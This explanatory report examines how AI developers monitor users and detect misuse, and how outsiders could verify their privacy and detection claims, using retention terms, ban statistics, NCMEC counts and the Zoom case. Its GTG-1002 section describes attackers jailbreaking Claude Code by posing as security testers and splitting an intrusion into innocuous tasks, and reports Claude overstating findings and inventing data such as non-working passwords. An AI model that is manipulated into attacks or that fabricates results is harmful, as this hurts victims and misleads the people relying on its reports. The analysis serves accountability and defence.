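# Verifying AI developers' reports on monitoring user data and detecting misuse

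## What do AI developers say about watching users and catching misuse?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies that offer AI models to the public monitor how people use them. They do this to catch misuse, meaning any use that breaks the company's usage policy or the law, such as planning an attack, running a scam or circulating sexual images of children. Software examines users' prompts, the model's replies and account activity, and employees or contractors read some of the conversations. The companies also promise users privacy, so they publish statements about how little they read and keep as well as how much abuse they find.

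Almost all information about how AI developers monitor users and detect misuse comes from the developers themselves, which hold the conversations and decide who else may see them. Customers, researchers, regulators and courts have looked for ways to check this information, including comparing published counts, inspecting access records, commissioning audits and using legal force. These checks have to start with what the companies claim, which varies a good deal between companies.

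### From a score to a police report

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings asking about a former colleague's daily routine, then asks about weapons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes step by step what would follow. Automated systems would review the conversation first. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, usually with a score), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

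Microsoft, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has described the scoring in more detail. According to Microsoft, one set of classifiers assigns a category and severity level to harmful text or images in prompts and replies. Another layer scores the customer's behaviour over time, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks intentional. Repeated attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards, raise the score. Scoring over time matters for the user in the example because none of the early questions is alarming by itself. OpenAI likewise says that, in its own systems, some risks become visible only over a long conversation or several conversations.

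Detection systems flag a conversation when its score passes a threshold that the company chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that can block a reply when a detection model marks the prompt as harmful, and more sensitive filters that the company may temporarily apply to users who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic acknowledges that these tools produce both false positives and false negatives. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

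Companies review flagged conversations differently. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. Microsoft normally has another AI model review a sample of the flagged material. An employee reads it only if the model is not confident enough or automated review is unavailable, and a manager must approve each employee's access. So when a company says it reviews flagged content, a person may not have read it.

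If OpenAI's reviewers find a bannable offence, the company aims to close the account at once, and it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal. Business customers get more lenient treatment. Microsoft emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, usually allows time to explain or fix the problem before it suspends access. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to the model), describes escalating responses, starting with an email, followed by usage limits, temporary suspension and finally closure.

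OpenAI refers some cases to the police. In August 2025 it said that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team, and that if those reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, "we may refer it to law ...". At that time it was not referring self-harm cases, citing users' privacy. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI says more firmly that it does notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It also says that its criteria are flexible, since a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. Under that wording, OpenAI could report the user in the example to the police even if the user had not stated a plan. OpenAI does not say in either post how many people it has reported.

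Each step also leaves records. By default, OpenAI writes "abuse monitoring logs" for all use of its API, even when nothing looks suspicious. The logs may hold prompts, replies and the classifiers' output, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or the need to prevent harm requires longer. A flag can lengthen the period greatly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, says the company keeps the prompts and replies in a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. For most of its own models, Google's cloud business logs a customer's prompts only after a classifier has detected something suspicious, and then keeps them for up to 90 days.

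Human review can extend how long developers keep chats. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may keep human-reviewed consumer chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Microsoft says that its automated review on Azure stores no prompts or replies, and that only material for human reviewers goes into a separate data store. The limits are vaguer after a ban. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to keep chats as long as it needs them to resolve disputes or combat violations.

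### The default terms

Most conversations are never flagged, and the usual terms apply to them. OpenAI sets out these terms for ChatGPT in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat FAQ*, and Microsoft sets them out for the consumer version of Copilot in an FAQ.

| Company | Ordinary consumer chats | Deleted or private chats | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Deletion within 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | API prompts and replies, up to 30 days |
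| Anthropic | No fixed term; the user can delete them at any time | Deletion within 30 days | Up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud |
| Google | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours for temporary chats, or with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Gemini API, 55 days; Google Cloud, up to 90 days for suspicious prompts on most Google models |
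| Microsoft | 18 months | The user can delete chats at any time | No number of days in the Azure data-privacy documentation |

These retention periods have exceptions for legal duties and security, and they also change if a user consents to training. For example, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, without identifying details, if the user lets it train models on them.

Consumers can use privacy settings to control training on their chats and shorten storage, but they cannot opt out of monitoring. If a Gemini user turns "Keep Activity" off, Google stops using their future chats to improve its models, unless the user sends feedback, but it still uses those chats to protect itself and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". Microsoft offers Copilot users no way to opt out of human review when it suspects a violation. It also partners with external research organisations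 to review Copilot conversations, for example to study how people look for extremist material.

Some business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), which means the developer does not store their prompts and replies after processing them, apart from stated exceptions such as images that a scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material. At OpenAI, a customer needs prior approval for ZDR and then becomes responsible for making its own users follow OpenAI's policies. Microsoft offers a similar exemption only to customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most Google models, but not customers on the standard online terms. In practice, large customers get a stronger privacy promise, and the developer knows less about what happens on their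 accounts.

Data retention is increasing for the most capable models. Google logs all prompts and replies, flagged or not, for up to 30 days for models it designates "Advanced AI", which include Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Some model providers grant exemptions. Anthropic also requires Google Cloud customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share the data with it for abuse monitoring.

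Microsoft's cell is empty, but its privacy page used to give a retention period. An archived copy from September 2024 stated that Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. In February 2025, a customer who signed as Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, that this sentence had disappeared. Two days later, a Microsoft employee replied that the 30-day limit still applied and pointed to a general data-protection contract. The employee may well be right, but a business that wanted to know how long Microsoft kept its prompts had to rely on a forum post, and it could notice the change only because someone else had saved the old page.

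### Two kinds of claim

A privacy claim is a company's statement that it does not read, keep or use certain user data. For example, Microsoft states that human reviewers can open a customer's Azure prompts only if the monitoring system has flagged them or if they are part of a potentially abusive pattern. A detection claim is a company's statement about the misuse it finds. OpenAI made one in a threat report, its published account of particular misuse campaigns, a little over a month after the August 2025 post on police referrals. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, when it began public threat reporting. The cases included an organised crime group, reportedly in Cambodia, and a Russian political influence operation.

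A single unauthorised reading would make Microsoft's statement false. OpenAI's count could be exact, but readers could still learn little from it about how well the company's monitoring works, because they would also need to know how many cases there were to catch.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations in a day and 100 of them are misuse. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are misuse, here 0.1%. The monitoring system flags 200 conversations, and 80 of those are misuse. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are misuse, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of misuse conversations that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

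The company can calculate precision by reading the 200 flagged conversations and counting the real cases of misuse. To calculate recall, it also needs to know how many cases it missed, and those 20 are somewhere among 99,800 conversations that nobody had a reason to open. If it had missed 720 cases instead of 20, recall would be 10% instead of 80%, but the company would still report the same 80 catches.

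The threshold also affects privacy. In this example, staff who check every flag at the first setting read 120 innocent conversations. If the company raises the threshold so that the system flags only 60 conversations, 54 of them real misuse, staff read only six innocent ones. Precision rises to 90%, but recall drops to 54%. A company can truthfully advertise the first setting as vigilance against abuse or the second as respect for its users, and a reader who sees only the advertisement cannot tell which trade-off the company made.

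### What it takes to verify a claim

Verifying a claim means examining evidence that would look different if the claim were false and that someone outside the company can access. A screenshot of a privacy setting, a description of a review procedure or a case study of a banned network can be honest and detailed but still fail this test if the company would have published the same thing whether or not the claim was true.

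Microsoft gives business customers a limited way to check that it has switched off storage for abuse monitoring, if it has approved their request to do so. They can look in the Azure portal for a property named "ContentLogging". According to Microsoft, the property appears, with the value "false", only if storage is off. If Microsoft approved a request but forgot to apply it, the customer would see that the property was missing. The check is much less likely to reveal a fault or deception deeper in the system, because Microsoft's own software produces the value, which could stay "false" even if a second copy of the prompts were stored elsewhere.

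VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it had been preserving deleted and temporary ChatGPT chats because of a court order. Some users accused the company of breaking its word. OpenAI's terms, as it restated them at the time, allowed this, since the company deletes a chat within 30 days unless it must keep it for legal or security reasons. But users couldn't tell from their accounts whether OpenAI had erased a deleted chat or kept it for the court, because the chat disappeared from the account either way.

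Protecting users' privacy conflicts with verification however a company words its terms, because the less data it keeps, the less anyone can check later. If a developer erases a customer's prompts as soon as it has answered them, nobody can leak them, but later investigators can't find out what the classifiers missed or whether a ban was fair. Privacy protections can also weaken the monitoring itself. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate when a customer has opted out of human review.

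Anthropic takes a middle course with flagged consumer chats, keeping the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. An examiner who arrived in the fourth year might therefore find a score marking a conversation as a violation but no conversation to compare it with. When a user deletes an unflagged chat, a 30-day clock for its removal starts, and someone who has misused the model has good reason to delete the chat. An outsider who wants to measure recall needs a sample of these unflagged conversations, which privacy promises give users the most reason to think nobody will read.

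## Why do critics refuse to take these reports on trust?

Critics of AI developers' self-reporting object that outsiders could not tell if a company lied, though they seldom accuse one of lying. They argue that only the developer holds the conversations, the flags and the records of who read what, that it chooses which cases to publish, and that it gains from looking watchful to governments and discreet to customers. They add that false reports are rarely exposed, and conclude that readers should give these reports little weight until someone independent can check them.

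None of this implies that any particular report is false, because whether a report is accurate is separate from whether outsiders can check it. But even an accurate report may deserve little weight, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a reader thinks a developer's monitoring is as likely to be good as poor. A developer with good monitoring will almost certainly have an impressive catch to publish, say with a probability of 95%. A developer with poor monitoring also catches somebody now and then and can publish its best case, so its probability might be 90%. After reading an impressive case study, the reader should put the chance of good monitoring at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, up from 50%. If a developer with poor monitoring could produce such a case only 10% of the time, the same calculation would give about 90%.

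### How well the argument holds up

Only the developer holds most of the data, but outsiders have some evidence of their own. Users have their own chats, a hacked business has its own server logs, and anyone with an account can test what a model will do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examines the safeguards of four developers that said their models might help people make biological weapons. One of them, xAI, said that its Grok models refused almost all harmful requests even without extra filters. Stein-Perlman objected that Grok did not refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent, though he allowed that xAI might have made its safeguards deliberately narrow.

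Tests like this show only the model's replies, so a tester can't find out whether xAI flagged the sarin requests or whether an employee read them. Stein-Perlman ran into a similar limit with other companies, whose safeguards seemed adequate if enabled but might not have been on all the time. Users do sometimes notice a filter. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, described Claude breaking off mid-sentence after he asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that a stray phrase had triggered a bioengineering filter. Users see no such sign when a chat is quietly flagged for a human to read.

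The companies' incentives are more mixed than the critics suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 13 AI companies disclose about themselves. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could bring lawsuits. A misuse report does some of both, because it advertises the company's vigilance but also reveals that its product helped a criminal. The incentive is more one-sided for privacy claims, since a company wouldn't gain customers by disclosing that its staff read more user data than it promised. An incentive to mislead doesn't prove that a company has misled anyone, but it removes one reason to believe the company without evidence.

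A developer can mislead readers with accurate case studies by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it investigates 200 misuse cases in a year, 150 found through outside tips and 50 by its own classifiers. If it publishes ten case studies, all from the 50, readers will think the classifiers find most of the cases. Readers can't correct for this unless the developer also discloses the total and how it chose the ten.

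The claim that false reports rarely come to light is the hardest to test because nobody has a list of the false reports that went undetected. Recall is hard to measure for the same reason. Researchers can still examine how the known false reports came to light.

### Zoom's encryption claims

In November 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with the video-calling company Zoom. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had misled users by claiming to offer "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means that only the people in a conversation can read it, not the company providing the service. According to the FTC, Zoom kept cryptographic keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020), summarizing the complaint, added that Zoom used weaker 128-bit encryption and repeated the end-to-end claim to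 customers who asked about its security.

Zoom settled these allegations, but there is little doubt about the central one, because Zoom acknowledged in April 2020 that its service was generally incapable of end-to-end encryption. By then, it had falsely claimed to offer this encryption for about four years. In the last few months of that period, its user base grew from 10 million to 300 million.

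Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FTC accuses Zoom of misleading users about strength of its security* (2020) reports that researchers had realised Zoom's security claim was untrue. People with the right skills could study Zoom's software because it ran on customers' own computers and sent data over networks that customers controlled. Customers had no comparable way to check what Zoom did with recorded meetings. Zoom told some of them that it encrypted recordings as soon as the meeting ended, but the FTC alleged that it left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. AI developers' privacy claims mostly resemble the claim about recordings, since they concern what happens to text after it reaches the company.

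### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) is a threat report on a hacking group that the company named GTG-1002. The report is long and unusually specific, so it is a fair test of the critics' argument.

Anthropic said that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers broke into "a handful" of the 30. They had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected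 organisations and the authorities. It claimed that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention, and that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

As evidence, Anthropic published an account of the attack's six phases, a diagram of the attackers' system and two examples with timings. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a human spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to steal. Anthropic published no logs, prompts or attack code, and it named no victims.

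Anthropic's full report gives 80–90% as Claude's share of tactical work, with humans contributing 10–20% of "total effort", but its website presented the figure as a share of the whole campaign, which is a different quantity. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that humans built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic derived its estimate from request volumes and activity patterns, and it acknowledged that it could see only Claude usage. The data would omit any work the attackers did without Claude, so the estimate could easily be too high, and Anthropic gave no range for that error.

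The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary, which had put the attack's speed at "thousands of requests per second". The new text says that Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is slower by a factor of hundreds or more. The full report also described several operations per second, so an attentive reader could have noticed the discrepancy, but only Anthropic had the records to establish which figure was right.

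Security researchers mostly complained about what the report left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained no indicators of compromise and that its techniques were off-the-shelf ones that existing tools already detect. Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as server addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. A consultant who goes by Kostas T made the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, scoring the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

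Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, defenders couldn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done equally well. Press reports, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), also raised doubts about the share of work attributed to Claude.

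The report gave less support for its attribution to China than for its other claims. An analysis in SC Media, a security publication, noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had yet publicly corroborated the finding, but added that this didn't make the attribution wrong. Klein later told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets fitted the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the attackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, since a group that wanted to look Chinese could keep them too. Another security company could check the overlap in infrastructure if it had the addresses.

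Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the story odd for a different reason. A Chinese state group could use its own private models, and a large American developer was likely to detect it. She suggested that the attackers might have wanted to be seen. Her theory is speculative, but it shows how much room the published evidence leaves for interpretation.

CyberScoop's article also overstated the episode, opening with the statement that the group used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", whereas Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

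### Ways to corroborate a threat report

The GTG-1002 report bundles several claims together, and different people could confirm each of them.

| Anthropic's claim | Who else could confirm it | What the public had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers broke into a handful of organisations | The victims and the security firms they called in | No victims named |
| The hackers worked for the Chinese state | Governments, or security firms that had tracked the same group | Klein's outline of the clues |
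| The hackers used Claude Code | In part, victims whose logs match Anthropic's; otherwise anyone who obtained the hackers' own files | A narrative, a diagram and two examples |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | Someone with both Anthropic's logs and a record of what the hackers did by hand | Anthropic's estimate |

Publishing indicators of an attack is the easiest way to let others check a report. A defender can search its own logs for the listed addresses and files, and a match is evidence that Anthropic didn't produce. But a match would confirm only that somebody attacked the defender from that infrastructure, not that Claude had any part in the attack.

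An investigator could confirm Claude's role by comparing Anthropic's logs with a victim's. Suppose Anthropic's logs show Claude sending an unusual request to the victim's server, and the server recorded the same request at the same second. If the victim had kept its log before Anthropic approached it, Anthropic could hardly have invented the match. Both parties would have to cooperate, but neither would have to publish anything. A few such comparisons, chosen by the investigator, would be better evidence than a longer narrative. They would still not settle how much the hackers did by hand, because that work may not appear in either log.

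The independence of sources matters more than their number. Anthropic is the listed author of the GTG-1002 report in Malpedia, an online library of malware and threat research, so an analyst who looks up the name there is sent back to Anthropic. Malpedia also tags the company's September 2026 misuse report with more than 30 other group names in the same style. Academic papers can also appear to strengthen a claim. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, writes that an OpenAI threat report "confirms" the risk that people will use chatbots for surveillance. OpenAI had reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests. That may well have happened, but Hussain's citation adds no independent evidence of it.

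### What the companies can answer

Developers can reply that the law already punishes false statements, and this does make an outright lie less likely. The FTC's order prohibits Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices and requires an independent assessment every two years. ITPro's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* reports that, once the settlement became final, each violation could carry a penalty of up to $43,280, which gives a company's lawyers good reason to read its privacy page carefully. But the penalty is for breaking the order, not for the years of false claims before it, and IAPP's *FTC Zoom agreement highlights security, dissents foreshadow the importance of privacy* points out that the settlement offered injured consumers no remedy. Deception law, which a later section covers in detail, also works best on definite statements. A claim of 256-bit encryption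 is either true or false, but Anthropic committed itself to much less when it wrote at the start of the GTG-1002 report that its safeguards were "generally effective".

A company may also say that publishing indicators warns the attackers. An attacker who sees its server addresses in a public report will abandon them, and defenders who were quietly watching those servers will lose track of the attacker. In the GTG-1002 case, this harm was probably smaller than usual, because Anthropic had already banned the accounts and the attackers must have known that someone had noticed. The harm also shrinks with time, so a company could publish old addresses after some months. The objection is stronger for detection methods, since details of what triggered a classifier would help the next attacker avoid it. Even there, companies can disclose something. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index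 described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level weakens security little or not at all. These descriptions are general, however, and much less sensitive than a list of an attacker's servers.

Klein mainly answered the complaint about missing indicators by saying that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with the company. This meets the practical complaint, because the people best placed to block the attackers got what they needed. Those recipients could also have found errors in Anthropic's claims, but the public can't tell whether they did. CyberScoop's article names none of them and quotes none who had found a match. A statement from one recipient,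 even an anonymous one released through a government agency, would have been an easy way to add a second source.

A disclosure that embarrasses a company can seem more credible, since people don't usually invent embarrassing things about themselves, but it can also promote the company's product. Anthropic admitted in a report that attackers had tricked its model into breaking into real organisations and had gone undetected long enough to launch their campaign. The same facts make its model look good at hacking, which can benefit a company that sells AI to security teams. Daniel Card, a security researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff", and Anthropic ended it by arguing that the abilities the attackers had exploited make Claude crucial for defence.

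Other admissions in the report are harder to read as advertising. Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic". These remarks weaken the headline claim and make it less plausible that Anthropic invented the whole affair. They do little to support the figure of 80–90%, which Anthropic could have miscalculated in good faith.

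### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates have a separate objection, which would apply even if every threat report were accurate. To catch spies among its users, a company has to examine everyone else's conversations too, and each case it publicises can then be used to justify more monitoring. After GTG-1002, Anthropic expanded its detection, improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It also called for more sharing of threat information across the industry. These steps may be sensible, but Anthropic did not discuss in the report how the extra monitoring would affect innocent users.

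One likely harm of monitoring is self-censorship. Hussain cites earlier research on AI risks, which warned that people censor themselves when they think someone is monitoring them. That research concerned language models making mass surveillance and censorship cheaper, so applying it to a developer checking its own chatbot is an extrapolation, but a plausible one. Someone who has read that a company may send a chat to the police might not ask its chatbot about an abusive partner or a violent thought.

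Developers can fairly answer that software does most of the examining and that the alternative is to let spies and fraudsters work undisturbed. Whether the monitoring is worth the loss of privacy depends on information that a threat report leaves out: how many harmless conversations a person read for each real case, and whether the company would have caught the campaign with less monitoring. Critics who object on privacy grounds and critics who want verification both need that information, but checking GTG-1002 from outside would mean letting more people see the logs.

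### What companies disclose about usage and monitoring

Wan and colleagues give the broadest picture of how much AI developers disclose. For the 2025 edition of the index, they wrote 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses statistics on how often it enforces its usage policy, and awarded a point for each adequate disclosure. The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points, down from 58 the year before. That drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because 55 of the 100 questions were new, others had become stricter and the set of companies was different. But seven of the nine companies that they scored in both years lost points.

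Several groups of questions bear on usage and misuse.

| | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% | 100% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% | 60% |
| Average of 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% | 69% |

"Usage data" covers how much people use a model, what for and where, and how long the company keeps their data. "Impact" covers who the users are and which products contain the model. The seven questions under "Post-deployment monitoring" cover topics such as rewards for people who report flaws, legal protection for outside researchers and disclosure of misuse incidents, but not how many conversations the company's staff read. Every company published an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may and may not do. Companies are much more willing to publish their rules than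 to describe what people do with their models. Microsoft has no score because it declined to take part.

OpenAI's score for usage policy partly reflects a change in what it published alongside its models. In material for the 2024 index, taken from the document released with GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems worked together and how it moved from warnings to suspensions and bans. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the equivalent document for o3, a 2025 model. OpenAI has since described its enforcement in separate posts, including the April 2026 account of how it refers users to the police, so some of that information is now published elsewhere.

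The scores measure how much a company discloses, whether or not it is true. Zoom could have earned a point for describing its encryption in 2019. A high score therefore means only that a company has disclosed enough for someone to start checking its claims. Most companies haven't disclosed that much about usage. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

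## What do published counts of bans and reports show?

Several AI developers publish regular figures on enforcement. Anthropic (2025) began in February 2025, when it opened its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. Its figures covered banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, government requests for user data, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. They did not include the number of conversations its staff read, so they are mainly relevant to its claims about detecting misuse.

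A company that publishes the same counts every six months can't pick flattering examples as easily as one that publishes case studies. But it still decides what to count, and readers have to work out what else could explain the numbers.

### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps the hub's earlier editions, so two years of figures are available. The success rates below come from dividing the hub's rounded totals.

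| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

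Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold. Appeals were about 3.5% of bans in both periods, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures.

The company may have banned more people by mistake, for example because it lowered a threshold or introduced a classifier that flags harmless accounts. It may also have banned people for different reasons. Anthropic originally described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy (Anthropic, 2025) and kept that wording for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The next edition also cited its consumer terms, commercial terms and Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products (Anthropic, 2026). A user whom Anthropic wrongly places in an unsupported country can probably prove the mistake more easily than a user whom it wrongly accuses of running a scam. More bans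 for location could therefore raise the success rate even if Anthropic had become no worse at spotting scams.

The longer list of policies is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic already used it for the second half of 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic (2026) used the same list for early 2026. The company may have begun enforcing the added policies on a large scale only in 2026, but readers can't tell because it doesn't break down the bans by policy.

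Growth in the number of users could explain more bans but not a higher success rate for appeals. A wave of automated sign-ups could also explain millions of bans, but bots rarely appeal, so appeals should then have fallen as a share of bans unless the real people who were banned appealed more often than before. Anthropic's reviewers may have become more lenient. They may also have cleared a backlog, as Anthropic doesn't state whether the successful appeals in one period could include some filed in the period before.

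The share of all bans that were wrong is probably between 0.4% and 10.6%. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but some people whom Anthropic wrongly banned will have given up or opened another account. If the 10.6% success rate for appeals applied to all bans, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff recheck a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and publishing the result.

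### Why a count does not reveal recall

As with flagged conversations, the same number of bans is consistent with high or low recall. Suppose a firm with 10 million accounts bans 10,000 of them, and 9,500 of those bans are correct. Its recall is about 90% if the service has 10,500 abusive accounts, and 10% if it has 95,000.

Appeals wouldn't help a reader tell the two cases apart. Abusers the firm missed have no ban to appeal, and the 500 people it banned wrongly would have the same reason to appeal in either case.

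Trends are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's bans fell by 37% between late 2024 and early 2025. The company may have become worse at catching abuse, abusers may have gone elsewhere, or a burst of fake accounts may have ended. The rise to 11.4 million is just as ambiguous, since Anthropic may have caught a larger share of abusive accounts or the same share of a much larger number. The hub doesn't give the total number of accounts, which was 10 million in the example. With that total, readers could calculate the share of accounts that Anthropic bans, but not its recall, which requires the methods in a later section.

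### Comparing reports with NCMEC's totals

Some counts are easier to trust because another organisation keeps its own count. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. NCMEC publishes yearly totals by company, so anyone could notice if a company misstated its number of reports.

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) compares the yearly number of reports that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, said they sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) with NCMEC's own counts. Grimm expected the 27 pairs of totals to differ by less than 1%. The differences were somewhat larger, but 25 were under 5%. In one of the two exceptions, Pinterest's count for one year was about 16% higher than NCMEC's. In the other, NCMEC counted about three times as many reports from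 Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, in 2020 as Aylo did. Pornhub explained that it had sent the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution". Grimm found no other company that had acknowledged and explained such a mistake.

The companies' own counts were lower than NCMEC's in 16 cases, higher in five and identical in six. Grimm suspects that companies want to look safe to advertisers and regulators, though the average gap was only 1.2% without the two exceptions. A gap that small might also result from counting duplicate or follow-up reports differently.

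AI developers' counts can be checked the same way, but only if the developer and NCMEC count the same unit. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75,027 reports containing 74,559 pieces of content. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites a *New York Times* article that put OpenAI's reports for those months at 75,000. If the newspaper got this figure from NCMEC, as it did the overall total in the same article, the two counts agree closely. For 2025, Anthropic published only the number of pieces of content, so its figures can't be directly compared with NCMEC's counts of reports. OpenAI's totals for reports and pieces of content are almost equal, but Anthropic's might be further apart because one report can contain several files.

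Anthropic switched to counting reports in 2026, so its total can be compared with NCMEC's once NCMEC releases its company totals for the year. Anthropic also began to break down its total, listing 12,614 reports from hash-matching, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new abuse material, and 193 for other offences such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 (1.7%) fewer than the 15,079 it gave as the total. The difference may be follow-up reports or cases that fit none of the three categories, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

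The breakdown helps explain why the numbers have grown. Anthropic mentioned only hash-matching until mid-2025 and then added classifiers, and the numbers have risen steeply since. The classifiers probably don't account for most of the rise, because hash-matching, which finds only known files, still produced about 84% of the reports in early 2026. Most of the rise probably came from more uploads of known files or wider scanning for them.

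### What a matching count leaves out

A company's count of reports can match NCMEC's exactly no matter how many cases the company missed. Coffren (2025), testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee on NCMEC's behalf, pointed out that the law requires companies to report abuse but not to take proactive steps to detect it. A developer that switched off its scanners would send few reports, and its count would still match NCMEC's.

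Changes in the law can also affect how many reports companies send. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records that companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a new law had made such reports compulsory. NCMEC regards the higher figure as a more realistic reflection of the problem, not as evidence that trafficking had grown twelvefold.

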